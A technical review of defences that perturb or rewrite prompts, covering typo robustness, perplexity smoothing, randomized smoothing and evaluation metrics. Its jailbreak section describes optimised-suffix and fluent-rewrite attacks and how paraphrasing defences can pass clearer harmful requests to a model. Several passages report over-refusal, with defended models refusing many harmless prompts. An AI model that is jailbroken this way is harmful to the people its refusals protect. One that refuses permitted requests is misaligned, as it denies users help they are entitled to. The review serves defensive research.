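# Perturbation-based defences for instruction-following language models: perplexity smoothing, instruction ensembling and their accuracy cost

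## Two kinds of bad prompt and how a defence is measured

Perturbation-based defences protect a language model by changing the input before it answers. Some rewrite words that look out of place. Others have the model answer several wordings of the same question and take a vote, or answer many randomly altered copies and combine the results. Researchers have applied these methods to two different problems. In one, an ordinary user mistypes an instruction and the model does the task badly. In the other, an attacker words a request so that the model gives a harmful answer it would normally refuse. A method can work on one problem and fail on the other, so the two problems need separate descriptions and measurements.

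### The instruction and the data sample

Many practical uses of language models combine a fixed instruction with changing data. A company that sorts customer reviews, for example, writes one line telling the model to label each review positive or negative, and a program attaches that line to every review. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) write the input as [P, x], where P states the task and x is the sample, the data for the task. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) call P the instruction, a fixed template that goes in front of each data point.

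A typo in one review can spoil one answer. A typo in the instruction sits in front of every review, and if it leads the model to misunderstand the task, the model can get all of them wrong. One of the test sets that Agrawal and colleagues used holds about 5,500 samples, so a single bad word there touches 5,500 answers. Zhu and colleagues put the difference formally. An attack on a sample looks for a change that raises the model's error on one pair of question and correct answer. An attack on the instruction looks for one change δ that raises the total error over the whole dataset:

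maximise over δ: Σ L( f([P + δ, x]), y )

Here f is the model, y is the correct answer for sample x, and L is a penalty for answering wrongly. Models differ greatly in how much accuracy they lose when an instruction is damaged.

### Malformed instructions

A malformed instruction describes the same task as the original, but its wording is damaged. Most experiments damage the wording using one of two programs built to fool text classifiers by altering data samples.

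DeepWordBug, introduced by Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, scores each word by how much the classifier's output depends on it, then misspells the highest-scoring words. It does this by swapping two characters ("Artist" becomes "Artsit"), substituting one ("Arxist"), deleting one ("Artst") or inserting one ("Articst"). The word-based classifiers of the time looked words up in a fixed dictionary, so they could not recognise a misspelled word.

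TextFooler, presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), replaces whole words. It ranks each word by how much deleting it changes the classifier's prediction. For each important word, it collects up to 50 close synonyms, discards those with a different part of speech, and checks that the sentence keeps roughly the same meaning. It then picks a replacement that changes the prediction or, failing that, one that lowers the classifier's confidence.

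Agrawal and colleagues used both programs to alter instructions. DeepWordBug changed the opening of one instruction from "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text and classify it" to "Evaluane the sentiment of the given text and clahsify it", and TextFooler changed it to "Estimating the emotion of the given text". A human reader can understand either version, but a spelling checker would catch only the DeepWordBug changes.

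Such damage may not resemble real mistakes. Zhu and colleagues present theirs as a simulation of what users type, and at least 85% of the people in their human study found the altered prompts acceptable. But the programs that make these edits search for ones that lower accuracy. The one that Agrawal and colleagues ran tries many edits and keeps those that lower it most, sparing only the answer labels and minor words such as "the". Scores on these instructions are therefore closer to a model's worst-case performance with typos than to its average. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, changed capitals, dropped punctuation, simulated hitting neighbouring keys and paraphrased, without selecting for edits that caused failures. They altered questions rather than instructions, and found that individual answers got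 better as well as worse.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems that screen prompts and answers, sorts the known techniques into several families. For defences that alter the input, the most important distinction is between attacks that add an optimised suffix to the request and attacks that rewrite the request in fluent prose. A program builds the suffix by repeated trial, and the result usually reads as gibberish.

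Malformed instructions and jailbreaks call for opposite treatment. When an instruction is malformed, the defence should recover what the user meant so that the model can give the right answer. In a jailbreak, the meaning is the problem, and a tool that tidies the wording may pass a clearer harmful request to the model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw this in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, where models paraphrased prompts before answering. On plainly unsafe questions with no jailbreak attached, the share that Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse rose from 7.5% to 31.5%, and five of the six models did worse than with no defence. But *SoK* (2026), a later survey, reports that a paraphrasing defence held the average success rate of nine jailbreak methods to 0.67% on a Llama 3.1 model of the same size. Paraphrasing seems to disrupt the attacker's wording but preserve the request.

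### Perplexity

Both literatures lean on perplexity, a number for how unlikely a language model finds a text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability given the tokens before it. For a text W of n tokens, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as

PPL(W) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log Pr(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

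that is, the exponential of minus the mean log probability per token. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If a typo cuts the middle probability to 0.001, perplexity jumps to about 25.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) observe in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that perplexity rises immediately when a text has grammar mistakes or does not follow from what came before. It therefore responds to both typos and gibberish suffixes, which explains its appeal. It is much less useful for detecting a request that has been rewritten fluently, because all the words are expected. Perplexity also depends on the model used to compute it, and defenders often use a different model from the one they are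 protecting. Agrawal and colleagues, for instance, computed it with GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

### Randomised smoothing

The other shared idea came from image classification, where tiny changes to a picture, invisible to a person, can flip a classifier's verdict. The general scheme has three steps: perturb, answer, combine. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of a picture, classify each copy, and return the most common class. They credit the technique to earlier work by Lecuyer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. Their own contribution was an exact guarantee. If the classifier picks the top class with probability p_A under noise of strength σ, and the runner-up with probability p_B, then no change to the picture smaller than

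R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can alter the combined verdict, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and a split of 90% to 10%, R is about 0.64, measured as straight-line distance over all the pixel values.

More noise gives a larger R but obscures the picture. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues report that accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.50 and 44% at σ = 1.00. The loss of accuracy was therefore present from the start, and the defender controls it by choosing σ.

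Randomized smoothing can be applied to text, even though text has no pixel values to perturb. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) presents it as a general method in which Gaussian noise is one choice among several. For prompts, the noise can consist of replacing characters or words. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, changes random characters in copies of the prompt and takes a vote over the responses. Combining the outputs is easy when the possible answers are a few fixed labels and harder when each copy produces a paragraph. Perplexity smoothing resembles this method mostly in name, since it produces a single rewritten instruction, with no random copies and no vote.

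### Clean accuracy and the performance drop rate

Clean accuracy is the share of samples a model answers correctly when the prompt has not been altered, either by an attacker or by accident. For a defended model, the relevant figure is clean accuracy with the defence switched on.

To compare damage across easy and hard tasks, Zhu and colleagues introduced the performance drop rate (PDR), the fraction of clean accuracy that an altered instruction takes away. Agrawal and colleagues apply it to defences by keeping the defence on in both conditions:

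PDR = 1 − (defended accuracy, altered instruction) / (defended accuracy, clean instruction)

Lower is better, zero means no loss, and a negative value means that the alteration happened to help. The denominator is the defended model's own clean accuracy. A defence that makes the model worse on clean instructions therefore shrinks the baseline for its own score. Two invented defences show what can go wrong:

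| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on altered instruction | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 60% | 57% | 1 − 57/60 = 0.05 |
| Defence B | 80% | 72% | 1 − 72/80 = 0.10 |

B is 20 points more accurate than A on clean instructions and 15 points more accurate on altered ones, so few, if any, users should prefer A, even though its PDR is half of B's. A system that labels every review "positive" has a PDR of zero, because altering the instruction never changes its accuracy. If the undefended model had a clean accuracy of 80% and both calculations used that as the denominator, A would score 0.29 and B 0.10, reversing their order.

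Real models show the same pattern. When Ackerman and colleagues altered factual questions, Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered 13% correctly both before and after, while Llama 3 70B fell from 37% to 33%. PDR computed from those averages is zero for Flan-T5-XXL and about 0.11 for Llama 3 70B, though Llama answered two and a half times as many altered questions correctly.

PDR therefore has to be read alongside clean accuracy. The danger is small in the experiments of Agrawal and colleagues, because every defence they tested stayed within about one point of the undefended model on clean instructions. This may not hold for other defences or tasks, so each new comparison has to check it again.

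Ackerman and colleagues raise two further objections. First, PDR is asymmetric. A fall in score from 0.8 to 0.1 gives 0.875, while the reverse gives −7, so a few large improvements can dominate an average. Second, PDR is undefined when the clean score is zero and the altered score is not. Both problems matter much more when a researcher computes PDR for each question, where a single wrong answer scores zero, than when they compute it over a whole test set.

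### Attack success rate and over-refusal

The basic measure for jailbreaks is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) computes it by averaging a judge's scores over all attempts, with 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. The judge may be a search for a telltale phrase, a trained classifier, another language model or a person, and ASRs from different judges are not strictly comparable.

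*A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) still uses ASR in an older sense, to measure how often an attack turns a classifier's correct predictions into wrong ones, with no harmful content involved. Conversely, *Robustness Over Time* (2023) computes a PDR for jailbreaks, using the refusal rate in place of accuracy. An ASR or PDR figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which threat it concerns.

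A model can get a low ASR by refusing everything, so ASR should be reported with over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%, for example by objecting before answering. Zhang and colleagues count both kinds as over-refusal; counting only full refusals would cut the Llama 2 figure by more than a third. They also found consistently more over-refusal on XSTest than on 1,000 ordinary user queries, so an XSTest figure overstates what a typical user would meet. *OR-Bench* (2024) provides a larger set of 80,000 prompts.

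A defence can stop a model from answering harmful prompts but make it refuse many more harmless ones. In one set of results in *SoK*, the model without a defence answered 2.51% of harmful prompts and refused 8% of harmless ones. With Erase-and-Check, which deletes pieces of a prompt and screens what remains, it answered no harmful prompts but refused 46.8% of harmless ones.

### The three costs

A defence can lower accuracy on ordinary tasks, make the model refuse harmless requests (over-refusal), and add computing time. Zhang and colleagues measure all three and point out that earlier work mostly looked at over-refusal alone. Defences against either threat can lower accuracy. Over-refusal is mainly a problem for jailbreak defences, since a model sorting reviews rarely has reason to refuse.

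Zhang and colleagues measure a defence's computing overhead by the extra tokens read and written, while Wang and colleagues measure the delay it adds to each answer and the extra memory it uses. The overhead also depends on whether the defence works on the instruction or on each sample. A defence that repairs an instruction can do so once and reuse the result for thousands of samples, whereas one that votes over five wordings runs the model five times on every sample.

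## How much accuracy undefended models lose on altered instructions

A defence against malformed instructions can do little more than restore a model's accuracy on unaltered instructions, so the accuracy lost without a defence limits what any defence can gain. Few recent studies measure that loss by altering only the instruction. Researchers usually add typos to the test question, or to a whole prompt that combines question and instruction. The distinction matters because a model can often infer a garbled "classify" from the rest of the instruction but cannot recover a garbled price in an arithmetic problem.

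### Instructions that people reworded

*Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Sun, Shaib and Wallace, 2023) reports an early experiment that changed only the instruction. Thirty-six graduate students wrote task instructions for MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-bench Lite, a mixed set of language tasks. The experiment compared the models' accuracy on these instructions with their accuracy on instructions they had seen in training. The new instructions were in correct English, so the experiment measured the effect of rewording, not typos.

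According to the paper's introduction, altered instructions lower the accuracy of Flan-T5 XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, by 6.9 points on average. In the paper's results table, the same model loses 2.2 points, falling from 61.4% to 59.2%. The five models in the table lose between 2.2 and 5.6 points overall, so 6.9 looks too high as a general estimate. Losses were much larger on some tasks. Alpaca 7B, a small model built on Meta's LLaMA, fell from 32.1% to 16.4% when sorting text into several categories.

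These models seem to have learned particular phrasings. On seven BIG-bench datasets, Flan-T5 XXL did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with an unfamiliar instruction for the right one. Developers have since trained models on much more varied instructions, and most recent models lose less accuracy when instructions are reworded.

### Typos and stray spaces

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, March 2026, revised October 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, three Llama 3 models and three Qwen 3 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, before and after altering the prompts in ways meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. An automated judge found that only five of 2,400 sampled edits removed information needed for the answer. The edits left intact a separate system instruction to put the answer letter inside a tag, so the results mostly show the effect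 of altering questions rather than instructions.

The table shows average results for six of the eight models, prompted without worked examples. Losses are in percentage points, and a negative loss is a gain. The last column shows the PDR calculated from the typo results.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Loss from typos | Loss from extra spaces | Loss from worst paraphrase | PDR for typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
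| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.3 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 5.5 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.3 | 9.4 | −1.8 | 0.21 |

Typos lowered every model's accuracy, while paraphrases hardly affected most models. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points to typos and more to runs of extra spaces, but at most 0.4 to a paraphrase. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that it may have made the questions easier by putting them into standard language. Their typo program gives each word a 50% chance of damage. Few people type that badly, so the typo results probably overstate the loss from ordinary users' typos.

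GPT-5 is the exception on paraphrases, and its results look odd more generally. It lost between 3.5 and 5.7 points under almost every mild edit, including spaces around punctuation, where no other model lost more than 1.1 points. Because the loss barely depends on the edit, it may have more to do with the model's minimum reasoning setting than with the wording.

Putting five quotation marks at each end of the prompt cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. This matches the paper's headline figure, an average loss of up to about 21%, which does not come from typos. The March version gave a maximum of 12%, which Tran (2026) still cites in *perturber*, a description of a tool for altering prompts.

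A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though even one swap in the order counts as a change. Rankings before and after typos still had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 means an identical order.

### Flipped answers and lost accuracy

Romanou and colleagues also report that prompt wording accounts for up to half of the variance in a model's results. This does not mean that the model loses half its accuracy. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question and P the version of the prompt. The variance then splits in two:

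Var(Y) = Var_D( E_P[Y | D] ) + E_D[ Var_P(Y | D) ]

The first term is large when some questions are consistently harder than others, and the second is large when the model answers the same question correctly in some versions but not in others. Suppose a model sees two questions in four versions each, and answers all four versions of the first correctly but only two of the second. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 comes from the difference between the questions and 0.125 from the versions. Wording therefore accounts for two thirds of the variance, regardless of which two versions the model got wrong.

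The share was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These are upper limits because the researchers ran each prompt only once and so could not separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs.

Answers can also change from right to wrong and from wrong to right in similar numbers, leaving average accuracy almost unchanged. Tran replaced words in science questions with commonly confused ones and found almost no net change in accuracy for any model, though about fifty of each model's answers changed. Average accuracy and PDR would not show this instability, but a user who needs the same answer every time would notice it.

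### Why misspellings do more harm than extra words

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (August 2026) tested a lighter kind of damage, with one wrong character in 10% of the words. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3.5 9B on reading comprehension, physical common sense, text continuation and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Each model answered 1,000 questions per dataset in each of three runs. Replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key lowered the models' accuracy by 11 to 15 points on average, and swapping two adjacent characters lowered it by 13 to 17. Adding fillers such as "um" had almost no effect.

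These losses are larger than most of the typo losses in *Brittlebench*, although fewer words were altered. The two sets of numbers cannot be compared directly because the models, questions and typo programs all differ.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the accuracy loss to the way models divide text into tokens. A familiar word may be a single token, but a misspelling such as "expkains" breaks into pieces that the model has rarely seen together. Across 4,160 questions that models had answered correctly before the text was altered, they answered wrongly more often when words were more fragmented. A direct test on 500 arithmetic problems gave mixed support. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.2% with keyboard errors and 66.2% with harmless padding of the same length, which fits the explanation. But it scored 68.2% with swapped characters, higher than with padding, even though swapping fragmented words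 as much as keyboard errors did.

### Model size and reasoning

Larger models tend to lose less accuracy, though not reliably. In *Brittlebench*, the PDR for typos fell from 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.11 for the 70B version. It fell less among the Qwen models, from 0.12 at 4B to 0.09 at 32B. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) damaged 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in benchmark questions and found no clear link between size and robustness in open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Phi-4, the largest, had the biggest drop on a test of multi-step reasoning, at 9.8%. Gemma 2 2B held steady or improved on a hard version of MMLU, perhaps because it had little accuracy to lose.

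Kodavali and Singh also altered prompts from an instruction-following test, but they changed the task itself, for example by requesting four responses instead of two. The average drop of 2.85% therefore shows how well models follow a different instruction, not a misspelt one.

Reasoning before answering has not closed the gap either. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off and at a high setting:

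| GPT-5.4 | Clean accuracy | With keyboard errors | With swapped characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| Reasoning high | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

Keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 points with it. The paper concludes that reasoning amplifies the damage, but the evidence is thin because the model answered only 400 questions, 100 per dataset. If the answers are independent, the 5.4-point difference between the two losses has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The effect also varied across datasets. On physical common sense, reasoning halved the loss from 16 points to 8.

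Romanou and colleagues had far more data for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly 84,000 questions, and found that asking the model to reason step by step slightly reduced the accuracy lost to word-level damage, from 2.79 points to 2.38. The two studies show that reasoning is no substitute for a defence, but they do not settle whether it helps slightly or does harm.

### How much of the loss comes from scoring

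Some of the measured loss may come from how answers are scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with twelve templates that varied the instruction's wording and the answer format. One common scoring method takes the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without using the model's written reply. With this method, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model compared the written replies with the correct answers, the standard deviation was half a point.

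This is strong evidence that scoring exaggerated the effect of rewording in some earlier work. Sun and colleagues scored their models by comparing the options in this way, although they say that checking for an exact match gave the same accuracy in most cases. Better scoring rules can also fix the problem without a judge. On mathematics problems, where the rule-based scorer recognised equivalent expressions, Hua and colleagues found little sensitivity to rewording with either that scorer or a judge.

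The artefact explains less of the variation in individual answers. People marked the replies to 300 questions under all twelve templates, and for 27% of the questions at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the share was 48%. These are the questions on which a vote over several wordings could help, even if average accuracy hardly changes.

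*JudgeSense* (2026) raises the objection that a judge can also be sensitive to its own instruction. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two equivalent instructions on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. Ten questions is a tiny sample, and choosing the better of two responses is harder than checking a reply against a known answer. The judging in *Flaw or Artifact?* looks more reliable, since a second judge gave nearly the same accuracies and human markers largely agreed.

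Hua and colleagues did not test typos, so their argument does not explain away the losses in *Brittlebench*. But scoring probably causes some of those losses too, because the scoring program accepts only a letter inside the required tag. When the prompt included worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%. Random guessing on questions with four or five options would give at least 20%, so many of its replies probably contained no answer the program could read.

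### How much a defence could recover

Damage to a question can destroy information that no later step can restore. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues swapped characters in arithmetic problems that models had solved in clean form, the answer became wrong 77% of the time if the swap affected a numeral and 33% of the time otherwise. A changed price is still a valid number, so a spelling checker or a measure of unlikely words will probably miss it. In a second experiment, damage to the relevant part of a problem lowered accuracy by 21 points, compared with 2.5 points for the same damage to an irrelevant sentence.

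Repairing whole prompts worked poorly. A spelling checker recovered 30% of the accuracy Llama 3.1 8B lost to keyboard errors on reading comprehension, but lowered accuracy further when the errors were swapped characters. Asking the model to repair its own prompt cut reading comprehension accuracy from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote passages that the questions depended on. A defence that edits only the instruction leaves those passages unchanged. Instructions also tend to be more redundant than arithmetic problems, so these results may understate what repairing an instruction can achieve.

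In *Brittlebench*, word-level edits to the prompt cut Qwen 3 32B's score on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied broken words from the prompt into its programs, which then failed to run even where the logic was right. Cleaning the prompt first could plausibly recover much of that loss, but only if the defence edits the sample as well as the instruction.

### Agents and the newest models

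*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten models, including the newer GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, as agents, which carry out long tasks by using software tools. The study used 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. The researchers either removed information from the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions, or added irrelevant or false material. On average, the models lost 21.8% of their clean score on professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, and 26.4% on tasks across software applications. On the professional tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6 and Claude Opus 5 from 81.0 to 68.2.

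These instructions are well formed. Missing details in the user's request did the most damage on the software tasks, and rewording a request cannot supply a missing fact. The agent has to notice that the fact is missing and ask for it. In 27 of the 30 failed DeepSeek-V4-Flash runs that Xu and colleagues examined, the model never remarked that anything might be wrong.

None of these studies measured the effect of typos on GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. The latest OpenAI and Anthropic models with typo results are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the typos in those tests were mainly in the questions. The evidence on typos in the instruction alone comes from older models, such as the Llama 3 and Flan-T5 models that Agrawal and colleagues tested.

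## How perplexity smoothing rewrites an instruction

Agrawal and colleagues tried several ways to recover the accuracy that Llama 3 and Flan-T5 lose when an instruction contains typos or substituted words. One of them, perplexity smoothing, treats low perplexity as a sign that an instruction is intact. A program replaces words one at a time, keeps the replacements that make the text more predictable, and passes the rewritten instruction to the model that does the task. In their tests, this lowered accuracy further.

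### The search procedure

Two small models carry out the rewriting. DistilRoBERTa is a masked language model, meaning that it fills a blank in a sentence using the words on both sides, and it supplies the replacement words. GPT-2 reads from left to right and computes the perplexity of each candidate instruction. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the instruction's perplexity changes. Skip stop words such as "the" and "of", and skip class labels such as 'positive' and 'negative'.
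2. Rank the words by that change.
3. Put a blank in place of the top-ranked word and have the masked model suggest k words for it. This gives k variants of the instruction.
4. Compute the perplexity of every variant and keep the β lowest.
5. Blank out the next word in the ranking and repeat steps 3 and 4, until n words have had their turn.

The variant with the lowest perplexity at the end becomes the new instruction. This is a beam search, which keeps several partial rewrites after each round instead of only the best one, so a word that ranks second in the first round can still end up in the final instruction if it fits better with the words chosen later.

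Agrawal and colleagues set n to 10 and both k and β to 5. They define a word's importance only as a function of the change in perplexity, presumably so that the words whose removal lowers perplexity most rank first. Typos are usually among these words.

A setting of ten is high for texts this short, since most of the 18 instructions in the study have ten or fewer eligible words, and some have only five. The ranking therefore mainly determines the order in which the program replaces words, and rarely excludes any. The program also blanks out correctly spelt words, and keeps them only if DistilRoBERTa includes them among its five suggestions and GPT-2 then scores them best.

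Agrawal and colleagues report that perplexity smoothing makes no substantial changes to clean instructions. Average accuracy on clean instructions was 79.3% with smoothing and 80.1% without. Clean instructions probably change little because a masked model is good at guessing one missing word when the rest of the sentence is intact. In a malformed instruction, the neighbouring words may also be damaged, which leaves the model less context for its guess.

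### A constructed example

The example below shows two rounds of the search. It is an illustration only: the typos, the candidate words and the perplexities are all invented, and no model produced them. The damaged instruction is:

> Evaluate the sentimnet of the given text and clasify it as 'positive' or 'negative':

The instruction's eligible words are "Evaluate", "sentimnet", "given", "text" and "clasify". Suppose its perplexity is 150. Removing "sentimnet" lowers it to 80, removing "clasify" lowers it to 105, and removing any other word barely changes it. The search then starts with "sentimnet" and uses the masked model to fill the blank in "Evaluate the ____ of the given text".

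| Round 1: word in the blank | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| quality | 88 |
| content | 91 |
| tone | 94 |
| meaning | 97 |
| sentiment | 99 |

The right word comes last, because people write about the quality or content of a text more often than about its sentiment. It still survives, since the program keeps five variants and there are only five. In the second round the program blanks out "clasify" in each of them and gets five suggestions every time, which makes 25 variants. It keeps these:

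| Round 2: words in the two blanks | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| quality … rate | 41 |
| quality … describe | 44 |
| content … describe | 45 |
| tone … describe | 46 |
| content … rate | 47 |

The correct pair, "sentiment … classify", scores 52 and drops out, and no later round can bring it back because the search visits each word once. The leading variant now reads "Evaluate the quality of the given text and rate it as 'positive' or 'negative'". Its perplexity has fallen from 150 to 41, but it describes a different task, and a model that follows it might label a badly written rave review negative. The three remaining rounds process words that were already correct.

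A real run could easily turn out better. The program never changes the class labels, and 'positive' and 'negative' strongly suggest sentiment. DistilRoBERTa can use them when it fills the blank, and GPT-2 should assign them a higher probability after "sentiment" than after "content". This indirect effect is the procedure's only protection for the task's meaning.

### Computing cost

For an instruction with ten eligible words, the ranking takes 11 perplexity calculations, one for the full text and one for each deletion. The first round of replacements takes five more. If the program then fills the next blank in all five surviving variants, each of the other nine rounds produces 25 new ones, so the replacement rounds need

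5 + 9 × 25 = 230 calculations

on top of the ranking. Agrawal and colleagues do not state whether every surviving variant goes forward. If only the leading one did, 50 calculations would be enough. The larger figure fits their settings better, since extending a single variant would create five new ones each round and leave a limit of five with little to do.

Either way, rewriting takes little compute, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, an instruction is a sentence or two long, and the program rewrites it only once.

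### Why low perplexity seemed a good target

The case for low perplexity comes from research on choosing prompts. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) proposed that a model performs best when a prompt's wording is similar to text that was common in its training data. Since training data is rarely public, they used perplexity as a stand-in for how common the wording was. For each task they collected about 90 to 180 prompts by writing a few, paraphrasing them with GPT-3 and translating them into other languages and back. They compared perplexity with performance for OPT models of up to 175 billion parameters and for Bloom, which has 176 billion.

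On AG News, where the model sorts news articles by topic, perplexity and accuracy were strongly negatively correlated for the largest OPT model (−0.77), so more predictable prompts tended to do much better. The same model showed almost no correlation (−0.04) on CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, and a slightly positive one (0.14) on film reviews. Using the three lowest-perplexity prompts for each task, a method called SPELL, beat handwritten prompts by an average of 1.8 points with OPT and 2.3 with Bloom, although it lowered Bloom's accuracy on AG News by 12.5 points.

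Some of the correlation may reflect other features of the prompts. In a word translation task, prompts that put the word in quotation marks had lower perplexity and better results. Among these prompts, the correlation for OPT weakened from about −0.45 overall to between −0.28 and −0.38.

In *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) found no general link between a prompt's perplexity and a model's accuracy. They wrote 550 prompts that differed in one respect at a time, such as tense, mood or a single synonym, and tested five models on six datasets. On a small dataset about whether one statement follows from another, lower perplexity went with higher accuracy for OPT 30B (a rank correlation of −0.59) but with lower accuracy for LLaMA 30B (0.46). Rarer words sometimes helped. An instruction-tuned version of OPT judged film reviews correctly 92.9% of the time when the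 prompt used the word "appraisals" for them and 88.8% when it used "reviews".

Both studies measured accuracy by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, a method that Hua and colleagues found exaggerates the effect of wording. The true effect of perplexity, whether it raises or lowers accuracy, may therefore be smaller than either study suggests.

More recent evidence supports the premise in cases where people have checked that rewording keeps the meaning the same. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite school arithmetic problems in more common and rarer words. They scored each version by the average frequency of its words, a measure that resembles perplexity but ignores context. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.5% of the problems in the common wording and 63.6% in the rare wording. Llama 3.3 70B solved 88.8% and 80.5%, respectively.

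Those figures cover only the problems that passed the check. Three annotators compared each original problem with its most common and rarest rewrites, and a problem passed only if all three were confident that the versions meant the same. Of 1,319 problems, 738 passed. In the other 44%, at least one careful reader was unsure about a capable model's paraphrases. Rare wordings may have caused many of these rejections, so 44% is not an error rate for fluent rewriting alone.

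The premise, then, is about prompts that already describe the task. Gonen and colleagues restricted their study to such prompts and warn that their findings may not hold for arbitrary text. Even their highest-perplexity prompts for CoLA were sensible questions, such as "Is this example correct English usage?". If R is the set of reasonable prompts for a task, their evidence concerns the first of these two searches, while perplexity smoothing carries out something closer to the second:

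choose x in R with the lowest PPL(x)

choose x among all reachable rewrites with the lowest PPL(x)

The second search covers more text, so it can reach lower perplexities, but its answer may fall outside R. Methods that only choose from a list avoid this problem. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses perplexity to choose among ready-made templates for Chinese text classification. On shopping reviews, a template about being pleased had a perplexity of 14 and gave 73% accuracy, while a nonsensical one about colours had a perplexity of 29 and gave 50%, no better than guessing. Choosing the template with the lower perplexity avoided the bad one in this case, and a person had written every candidate for the task.

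### Fluent rewriting and faithful rewriting

Perplexity measures how fluent a rewritten instruction is, but not whether it still specifies the same task as the original. A method that rewrites text freely therefore needs some other way to keep the rewrite faithful.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting*, build both into the rewriting. Their method writes a new instruction token by token, choosing each token x to maximise

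α · log P_target(x | new text so far) + (1 − α) · log P_para(x | request to paraphrase, original instruction, new text so far)

The first term rewards tokens to which the model running the task assigns high probability, which lowers perplexity. The second rewards tokens that fit a paraphrase of the original instruction. In the experiments, a single model computes both probabilities, with the original instruction included in its input only for the second term. The weight α balances the two terms and defaults to 0.5.

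In one example, the original instruction is a request to judge an excerpt's sentiment, followed by a string of random characters. At low and middle weights, the method removes the random characters and preserves the task. At the highest weight shown, it produces "Determine the remainder when 101 is divided by 10." This is unrelated to the task but has by far the lowest perplexity of all the versions, 4.5 against 78 for the original.

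The same thing happens across whole datasets. Averaging their results for Mistral 7B over seven classification tasks gives:

| Weight α on low perplexity | Average perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 14.5 | 68.7% |
| 0.1 | 14.3 | 68.7% |
| 0.3 | 13.0 | 70.3% |
| 0.5 | 11.9 | 71.4% |
| 0.6 | 10.6 | 71.3% |
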